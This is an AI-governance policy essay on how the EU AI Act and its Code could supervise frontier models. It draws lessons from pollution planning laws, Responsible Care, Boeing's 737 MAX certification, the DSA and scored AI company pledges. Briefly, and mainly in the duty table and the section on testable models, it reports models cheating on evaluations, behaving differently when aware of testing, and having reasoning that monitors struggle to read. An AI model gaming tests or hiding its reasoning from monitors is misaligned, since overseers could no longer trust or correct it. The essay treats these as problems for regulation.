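A restriction on hosted models may not last long either if other developers soon publish an equally capable model. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the most advanced models by about four months. Suppose Larkmoor releases a model on 1 June 2028 and gives only vetted security teams access to its strongest hacking abilities. If the estimate still holds and applies to those abilities, an open-weight model could match them by about 1 October. The restriction would have given hospitals about four months to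 find and fix their weaknesses.

That time is useful, but it is short for a public authority. It is less than the six months that can pass between updates to a model report. An external evaluation, including the search for an evaluator, could take eight weeks, roughly half of the time available.

The estimate is an average, so it shouldn't determine policy on its own. Open models might catch up faster in general programming than in a specialised form of hacking, or a developer might remove dangerous abilities before publishing its weights. The AI Act also covers open-weight models with systemic risk, and stricter supervision of their providers could lengthen the delay. Such supervision would be less effective against a foreign developer that has no European business for the Commission to threaten.

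The same delay affects security duties, because the Code's security commitment lapses once anyone can download a more capable model. If open models catch up in four months, the commitment could lapse for many models within a few months of release. That seems reasonable when the open model is at least as good at the dangerous tasks. But a closed model could be worse than the open one overall and still better at hacking, so the AI Office should require a comparison on those tasks before accepting that theft no longer matters.

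A regulator has the best opportunity to act on an open-weight model before the weights are published. The Code suggests that a company could withhold the weights at first. Larkmoor could run the model as a hosted service for several months, fix the faults that appeared and then decide whether to publish. Researchers would have to wait for the benefits of an open model, but Larkmoor could still change its mind during that period.

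### What each duty needs

| Feature | Duties that need it | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | What a regulator can do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable ability | Risk tiers; limits on release | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating | Require results under several scoring rules; treat an uncertain result as over the limit |
| Same behaviour in tests and use | Evaluation before release | Awareness of testing reduced covert actions in Apollo Research and OpenAI's experiments | Compare tests with internal and customer use; limit unsupervised work |
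| Readable reasoning | Monitoring; incident investigation | OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra | Monitor actions; reject justifications that depend on reading the reasoning |
| Stability after assessment | Model reports | Agents' abilities and behaviour vary with tools, prompts and surrounding software | Approve only tested conditions; repeat tests regularly |
| Traceable actions | Incident reports; responsibility for harm | Researchers linked OpenAI's agents to the RubyGems attack long afterwards | Require identifiers and logs; make one participant responsible by default |
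| Reversibility | Withdrawal, recall and staged access | Open-weight models trailed by about four months, according to Epoch AI | Decide before publishing weights; use the delay to repair weaknesses |

Because of these weaknesses, some people want the law to require models that outsiders can test, read and correct. Others would rely more on duties that work even when nobody understands the model well.

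### The case for requiring testable models

The best argument for such a requirement is that companies choose most of these features themselves. A developer decides whether to use a looped design, whether to penalise a model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning, and whether to build a reliable way to shut an agent down. If the law takes those choices as given, a company can make its model cheaper in ways that also make the company harder to supervise. Airlines aren't allowed to save money by leaving out the flight recorder, and it isn't obvious why AI developers should be allowed to do the equivalent.

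Competition strengthens the argument. Suppose Larkmoor could halve its running costs with a design that hides most of the model's reasoning. It might prefer the readable version but fear losing customers to a cheaper rival. A common rule would let every developer keep reasoning readable without losing business to the others. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, made a similar point to Pachocki. He wrote that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, so the industry needed a shared standard with careful technical specifications.

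O'Keefe and Winter argue that gains in capability must not make a model harder to scrutinise. They worry that accountability suffers when an agent causes harm and nobody can determine how or why. A readability requirement would help victims and courts as well as the AI Office.

Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that bipartisan bills in the US Congress include evaluations before deployment and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, though none has become law. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that California published recommendations for legislation on 18 November, including security standards, continuing oversight of developers and powers to respond to emergencies.

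The main difficulty is defining the requirement. Companies could easily satisfy a rule that required only reasoning in ordinary language by producing neat explanations that had little to do with the model's decisions. A better rule would require a test of whether monitors can detect misbehaviour. For example, an evaluator could collect 200 runs in which it had instructed the model to break a rule and mix them with ordinary runs. If monitors found 190 of the 200 and wrongly flagged few ordinary runs, the company could claim a 95 percent detection rate under those conditions.

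Even that number would have limits. The model might behave differently when it broke a rule without being told to. Companies would also be tempted to train for the test, so the regulator would have to change the tasks often and keep some secret. A fixed minimum could also become outdated, a problem that Schuett and colleagues identified with detailed rules.

If a looped design really uses half the computing power, banning it could make AI services more expensive and increase their energy use. An outright ban would be hard to justify for a model that only sorts photographs, but much easier to justify for agents that write and run software without supervision, because a hidden plan could do serious damage there.

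The EU may be able to impose some version of this requirement without amending the Act. Article 55 already requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and a signatory must justify its claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the model's design makes the necessary evidence unavailable, the justification should fail. A provider could object that the Act regulates risk and doesn't give the Commission power to choose an architecture. The Commission's position would be easier to defend if it accepted any design whose provider could supply equally good evidence in another way.

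### The case for duties that need less knowledge

The alternative view starts from how poor current measurements are. If specialists can't say whether a model's time horizon is 11 hours or 270, a law that depends on the answer may provide only an appearance of control. Requiring companies to produce better evidence won't help if nobody knows how to produce it. Supporters of this view would put more effort into measures that protect people under a wide range of assumptions about the model.

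Security is the clearest example, because encrypting the weights and limiting who can copy them helps whether the model is slightly or extremely dangerous. OpenAI required its strictest security for work on Astra because it had determined that the models "may" have a critical level of hacking ability. A significant amount of work stopped until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems. The company later concluded that Astra had reached the critical level, so waiting for proof would have left the model less protected during development.

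Staged release also needs less advance knowledge. Larkmoor could give a new agent to 100 vetted customers, then 10,000, and then everyone, pausing at each stage to check for problems. Suppose a serious fault appears in one of every 1,000 customers' work each month. There is about a 10 percent chance of seeing it in a month with 100 customers, and it is almost certain to appear with 10,000. The second stage would therefore probably reveal a fault that the tests and the first group had missed, before the agent reached millions of people. Staged release works well for common faults but poorly for a catastrophe that could happen the first time a single customer misuses the model.

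Liability requires even less of the regulator. A court can decide after an accident who should pay, which gives the company a reason to find and prevent risks that no official thought to list. The company can use any design as long as it pays for any damage, and this flexibility is valuable because AI methods change faster than legislation.

The incentive weakens when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose Larkmoor could spend $50 million on a safeguard that reduces the annual chance of a $30 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The safeguard prevents expected damage of $150 million a year, so it is worth buying. But if Larkmoor would go bankrupt after paying $3 billion, its own expected saving is only $15 million a year, and on financial grounds alone it would skip the safeguard. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, although insurers would want to measure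 the risk themselves.

These duties also depend on features of the model. A court can assign liability only if someone can trace the agent, and a company can't reverse a staged release after publishing the weights. Security requires the least knowledge of the model, but it doesn't prevent misuse by a paying customer. Relying on these duties alone would also leave nobody with a clear duty to look for dangers before they appear, and imposing that duty is a large part of Article 55's purpose.

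Regulators could combine the two approaches by requiring strong security and traceable agents for every systemic-risk model, then linking wider access to the quality of the company's evidence. If Larkmoor could show that monitors reliably detected misbehaviour, its agent could work for longer without human approval and reach more customers. If it preferred a cheaper design with unreadable reasoning, it would have to accept tighter limits until it could show convincingly in another way that the agent was safe. The company would then bear the consequences of choosing a design that is hard to test, and the AI Office wouldn't have to decide in advance which architecture is best.

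## Judging whether the scheme changes what companies do

A developer could follow every rule, publishing a framework, testing its models and filing every report on time, and still release the same models with the same safeguards on the same dates as it would have without any law. The public would then have gained nothing from the law except the paperwork.

Suppose Larkmoor begins making five hundred attempts at each hacking task in the year it signs the Code. The Code may be the reason, or a bank may have refused to buy the model without better tests. To find out, someone has to estimate what Larkmoor would have done without the Code, usually by looking at similar companies that don't have the duty. This is hard for advanced AI because there are few developers and the EU's duties cover most of them. The best evidence therefore comes from industries with thousands of sites, where only some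 sites had to comply with a rule.

### Plans that reduced pollution

In the 1990s, fourteen American states required factories to plan how to cut their use of toxic chemicals. The laws set neither a method nor a target, so they closely resemble the duty to write a safety framework. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report an estimate from related work by Bennear that these plants cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable ones.

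This is strong evidence that a duty to plan can change what plants do. Its main weakness is that the plants reported their own releases. They also had to report a chemical only above a certain quantity, such as 10,000 pounds used in a year. A plant that went from using 10,500 pounds to 9,500 could stop reporting, and its releases would appear to fall to zero when its use had fallen by only about 10 percent. Bennear checked separately whether plants under the planning laws reported fewer chemicals. A study of AI developers would need a similar check, because a company that trains its next model just below a compute threshold may drop out of the records without becoming any safer.

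Better supervision can also distort the figures. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* finds that reported releases may rise or fall under closer monitoring, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A rise might only mean that plants are reporting more honestly. A companion paper, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, estimates that state pollution-prevention programmes cut the average plant's releases by 11 to 15 percent. Fees and penalties for not reporting worked only for chemicals that were easy to monitor.

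Evidence from food safety also offers some support. *Leashes Not Guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites research that found fewer foodborne illnesses after the government required food companies to plan for contamination. Coglianese and Crum favour the same approach for AI but warn that it does not guarantee good results.

Other programmes described by Coglianese and Nash had weaker effects. More than 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal scheme that began in 1998. These firms had made large improvements since 1992, but many of them came before the scheme existed. A separate survey of 3,200 factories compared those whose customers had made them adopt an environmental management system with those that had no system. The first group reported better energy use, more recycling and fewer spills, but did no better in other respects.

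Several experts at the conference behind Coglianese and Nash's article doubted that planning alone could lead a firm to make a large investment or change its strategy. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply Bennear's result to AI. A planning duty probably works best when the plan reveals a problem that is cheap to fix, such as a leaking valve or an unencrypted copy of a model's weights. Delaying a model that investors expect next month is expensive, and the pollution data don't show that a duty to plan would make a company do it.

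### Responsible Care, a scheme without penalties

The chemical industry is a test case for letting companies write the rules without punishing those that ignore them. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989, the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme with more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association an annual report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

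King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit that year:

Relative emissions = *E* − (*α* + *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*s*²)

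Here *E* is the plant's actual weighted emissions and *s* is its size. King and Lenox estimated *α*, *β*₁ and *β*₂ separately for each industry and year. A plant that emits 100 units scores −50 if similar plants emit 150, and +40 if they emit 60.

Firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved no faster than non-members. In one analysis they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. Estimates with that control rely on firms that joined or left during the study, and there were few of these, as membership grew only from 130 to 160. The evidence that the programme did no good is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

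A member could still have truthfully claimed progress, since the industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. But only non-members began improving faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it, which would mean it helped in a way its members didn't intend. They acknowledge that the results could also reflect members reporting their emissions more carefully, and that the programme may have improved things the study didn't measure, such as worker safety.

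King and Lenox think membership in Responsible Care worked partly as a "smoke screen", because it made careful and careless firms look alike. After an accident, a company could point to its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. A signature on the Code could serve the same purpose if customers treated it as proof of safety. But signatories face a regulator that reads their reports and can fine them for breaking the Act, and Responsible Care had no such regulator. The nuclear industry's self-regulatory body did have one behind it, and King and Lenox cite research that judged the body highly successful.

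The chemical programme later changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise. The 2000 result is therefore evidence only about the early version. It is also a reason to let outsiders measure such schemes, since the companies' own annual reports had not exposed the problem.

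### Boeing's engineers as the regulator's eyes

A scheme with a powerful regulator can still fail if the regulator relies on the company to check itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long delegated much of aircraft certification to manufacturers' employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 people paid by the company acted for the agency, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it properly. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA had received information about the changes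 in fragments.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the most detailed inquiry in September 2020. It found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, a delay that Boeing recognised could be catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who answered perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

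Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and recommended improving it. Commercial flying had also become very safe during decades of delegation, so one disaster can show how the arrangement can fail but not how often it does. The person who found the problem worked for the company that would have to pay for it, and the regulator had too few staff to find problems it wasn't told about. Congress responded in December 2020 by giving the FAA the power to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and by prohibiting companies from interfering with their work.

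Larkmoor's chief risk officer is in a weaker position than Boeing's representatives were, because she has no formal duty to the AI Office. The AI Office doesn't approve models before release, so it can't give customers the false assurance that an aircraft certificate gave passengers. But its small safety unit would depend on the company much as the FAA depended on Boeing. The unit could test that dependence by choosing a few results at random from a model report and asking the engineers who produced them for everything they had told their managers.

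### From a pledge on disinformation to a duty

The EU has already turned one voluntary code for technology companies into part of a law. In 2018, companies including Facebook, Google and Twitter signed a Code of Practice on Disinformation and promised, for example, to make political advertising more transparent. In 2020, the European Commission found that the signatories' reports did not use common metrics, so nobody could properly judge whether the promises were working. A stronger version in 2022 contained 44 commitments and 128 measures. Twitter, now X, left the code in 2023.

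In February 2025, the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The change took effect in July 2025. Signing remained voluntary, but auditors had to check whether signatories kept their commitments, and the code became a benchmark for the legal duty to reduce disinformation risks. As the change approached, Google told the Commission that it would not carry out the fact-checking commitments for its search engine and YouTube.

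Google's withdrawal has two possible explanations. The company may never have intended to keep the promise and dropped it once somebody was going to check, in which case the hardening of the code only revealed its true position. Or the prospect of legal consequences may have ended a practice that would otherwise have developed. In either case, a count of signatures would not have shown the withdrawal. Anyone judging the General-Purpose AI Code should record which commitments each company accepts and whether the list gets shorter when the Code is revised.

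The DSA is the closest precedent for the AI Act's systemic-risk duties. Hacker and colleagues explain that it covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must assess four groups of risk: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to children and public well-being. They must also reduce these risks, pay for an independent audit every year and publish the results. Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, but they also describe criticism that the DSA's open-ended list leaves regulators and platforms to negotiate what each risk means.

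The best example of a changed product, though a small one, is TikTok's removal of a rewards feature in the EU. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing whether it might be addictive. The Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them within days, and in August it made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU. Because TikTok had a duty to assess new features, the Commission could act on the missing assessment without first proving that the app had harmed anyone.

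Its case against X took much longer. The Commission opened it in December 2023 and imposed the first fine under the DSA, €120 million, two years later. The fine was for misleading users with blue check marks, keeping an inadequate database of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. The Commission could establish these breaches without deciding whether X had assessed a systemic risk well enough, which is more open to argument than whether a database works. This resembles the pollution programmes in which penalties worked only for chemicals that were easy to monitor. Under the AI Act, missing training-data summaries may lead to fines sooner than weak hacking tests.

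X's later record also shows why annual assessments are poor evidence of safety. Its AI chatbot, Grok, produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent, and the images spread on the platform. Hacker and colleagues call this a nearly perfect example of the risk of building a model into a large platform. In January 2026, more than two years after X became subject to the DSA's duties, the Commission opened a new investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risk before adding Grok's features.

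### Scoring AI companies against their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight commitments that AI companies began making in July 2023. These included letting outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, protecting unreleased weights and reporting on safety. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

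The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only in July 2024. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

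Companies scored particularly badly on protecting their model weights, with 11 of the 16 getting zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 percent and 22.9 percent. The lower one must be right, because no company got more than two of the three points, and even if the other five had all got two, the average would have been only 20.8 percent. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights, since publishing the details of its security could help thieves.

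Other scores are too generous. A company that makes no audio or image models automatically received all four points for labelling such content, worth 13 percentage points, as much as Apple's entire score. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The scorers' agreement was also only moderate. They gave the same answer 75.6 percent of the time, but they would have agreed about half the time if both had answered "yes" at random to 53 percent of the questions. Corrected for chance, their agreement score is only about 0.5 out of 1. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments, which would also make it hard for a prosecutor to establish whether a company had kept its promises.

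The study shows what companies disclosed and gives a rough idea of how their practices differ. It can't show that the pledges changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The early signatories scored much higher than the later ones, but Wang and colleagues think this is probably because the early signatories' business already fitted the commitments.

In late 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' written safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Few frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the level of capability at which the company would pause development. The researchers calculated that a company could reach 52 percent just by adopting the best practices already found across the twelve frameworks. This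 makes it harder for a company to argue that better practice is impossible, though a company could still ignore a framework that scores well.

The new laws allow a test that is clearly better than a single score. Researchers could score the same companies before and after a law takes effect, both on subjects the law covers and on some it doesn't. Suppose disclosure about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 covers, rises from 50 to 80 percent, while disclosure about children's safety, which it doesn't cover, rises from 50 to 65. The second rise would suggest that companies were becoming more open in general, so the law might explain only the extra 15 points in the first. The test would miss any effect the law had on disclosure about children's safety.

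### The end of a pledge to pause

A company may score well on a commitment one year and drop it the next. In 2023, Anthropic promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It removed that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

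Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might become less safe. The company was more open about the change than it had to be, since it could have kept the promise and interpreted "adequate" loosely. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *Time* that the change was understandable but worrying. He feared that without firm limits, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment causing alarm.

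The critics make the stronger case about the old promise's purpose. Commercial pressure is strongest when rivals are closest, so a pledge that lapses at that point gives little protection when it is most needed. But Anthropic is probably right that one company's pause would achieve little if its rivals carried on. Both points favour a common legal duty over separate promises.

The revision also shows what law adds to a pledge, because Anthropic can't remove its commitments under the EU Code by rewriting its own policy. Anthropic has signed the Code, which commits it to hold back a model with unacceptable risks, however close its competitors are. But it still chooses the criteria for an acceptable risk, so an assessor should check whether those criteria changed in the same direction as the policy.

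### Four signs to look for

One useful sign is a release that the company delayed, restricted or changed because of an assessment. The assessor should ask for the document that prompted the decision and check that it predates the decision. A company may call a delay a safety measure when the product wasn't ready, especially if regulators reward delays. A company that fixes problems early may never need to postpone a release. Smaller changes, such as engineers removing a tool from an agent after a bad test, can therefore be more informative, particularly if they cost the company sales.

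Another encouraging sign is that outside evaluators sometimes contradict the company and it publishes their findings anyway. METR's criticism of the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is an example. Complete agreement is harder to interpret, because the company may be right or may have hired an evaluator who wanted to be hired again, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did. Disagreement can also mislead, since two competent teams using different tools may get different results. The company's response matters more, including whether it reran the disputed test or merely replaced the evaluator.

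An assessor should also compare successive versions of a framework with test results from the same period. If Larkmoor raises its limit for hacking from 40-hour tasks to 80-hour tasks a month after its model reaches 35 hours, the assessor should look closely at the reason. Larkmoor may have a good one, such as better defences at the hospitals it worries about. An unchanged limit doesn't prove discipline either, because it may have been too high from the start.

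Finally, a company that watches its models carefully should report most incidents before journalists or researchers discover them. The raw number of reports is a bad measure, because it rises with honesty and better monitoring as well as with danger. A company could also report dozens of trivial faults to look open. A more useful figure is the share of incidents that the company caught, which an assessor can estimate by comparing two independent lists:

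*N* ≈ (*A* × *B*) ÷ *M*

Here *A* is the number of incidents the company reported, *B* is the number outsiders found independently, *M* is the number on both lists, and *N* is the estimated total. If Larkmoor reported 40 incidents and outsiders found 10, of which 4 were already on Larkmoor's list, the estimated total is 100, and Larkmoor would have reported about 40 percent of them. The true share is probably lower, because dramatic incidents tend to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

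The calculation requires a regulator that receives reports and outsiders who are free to look for what is missing from them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The EU's reporting duty covers only serious incidents, and a handful of those a year would be too few for a reliable estimate.
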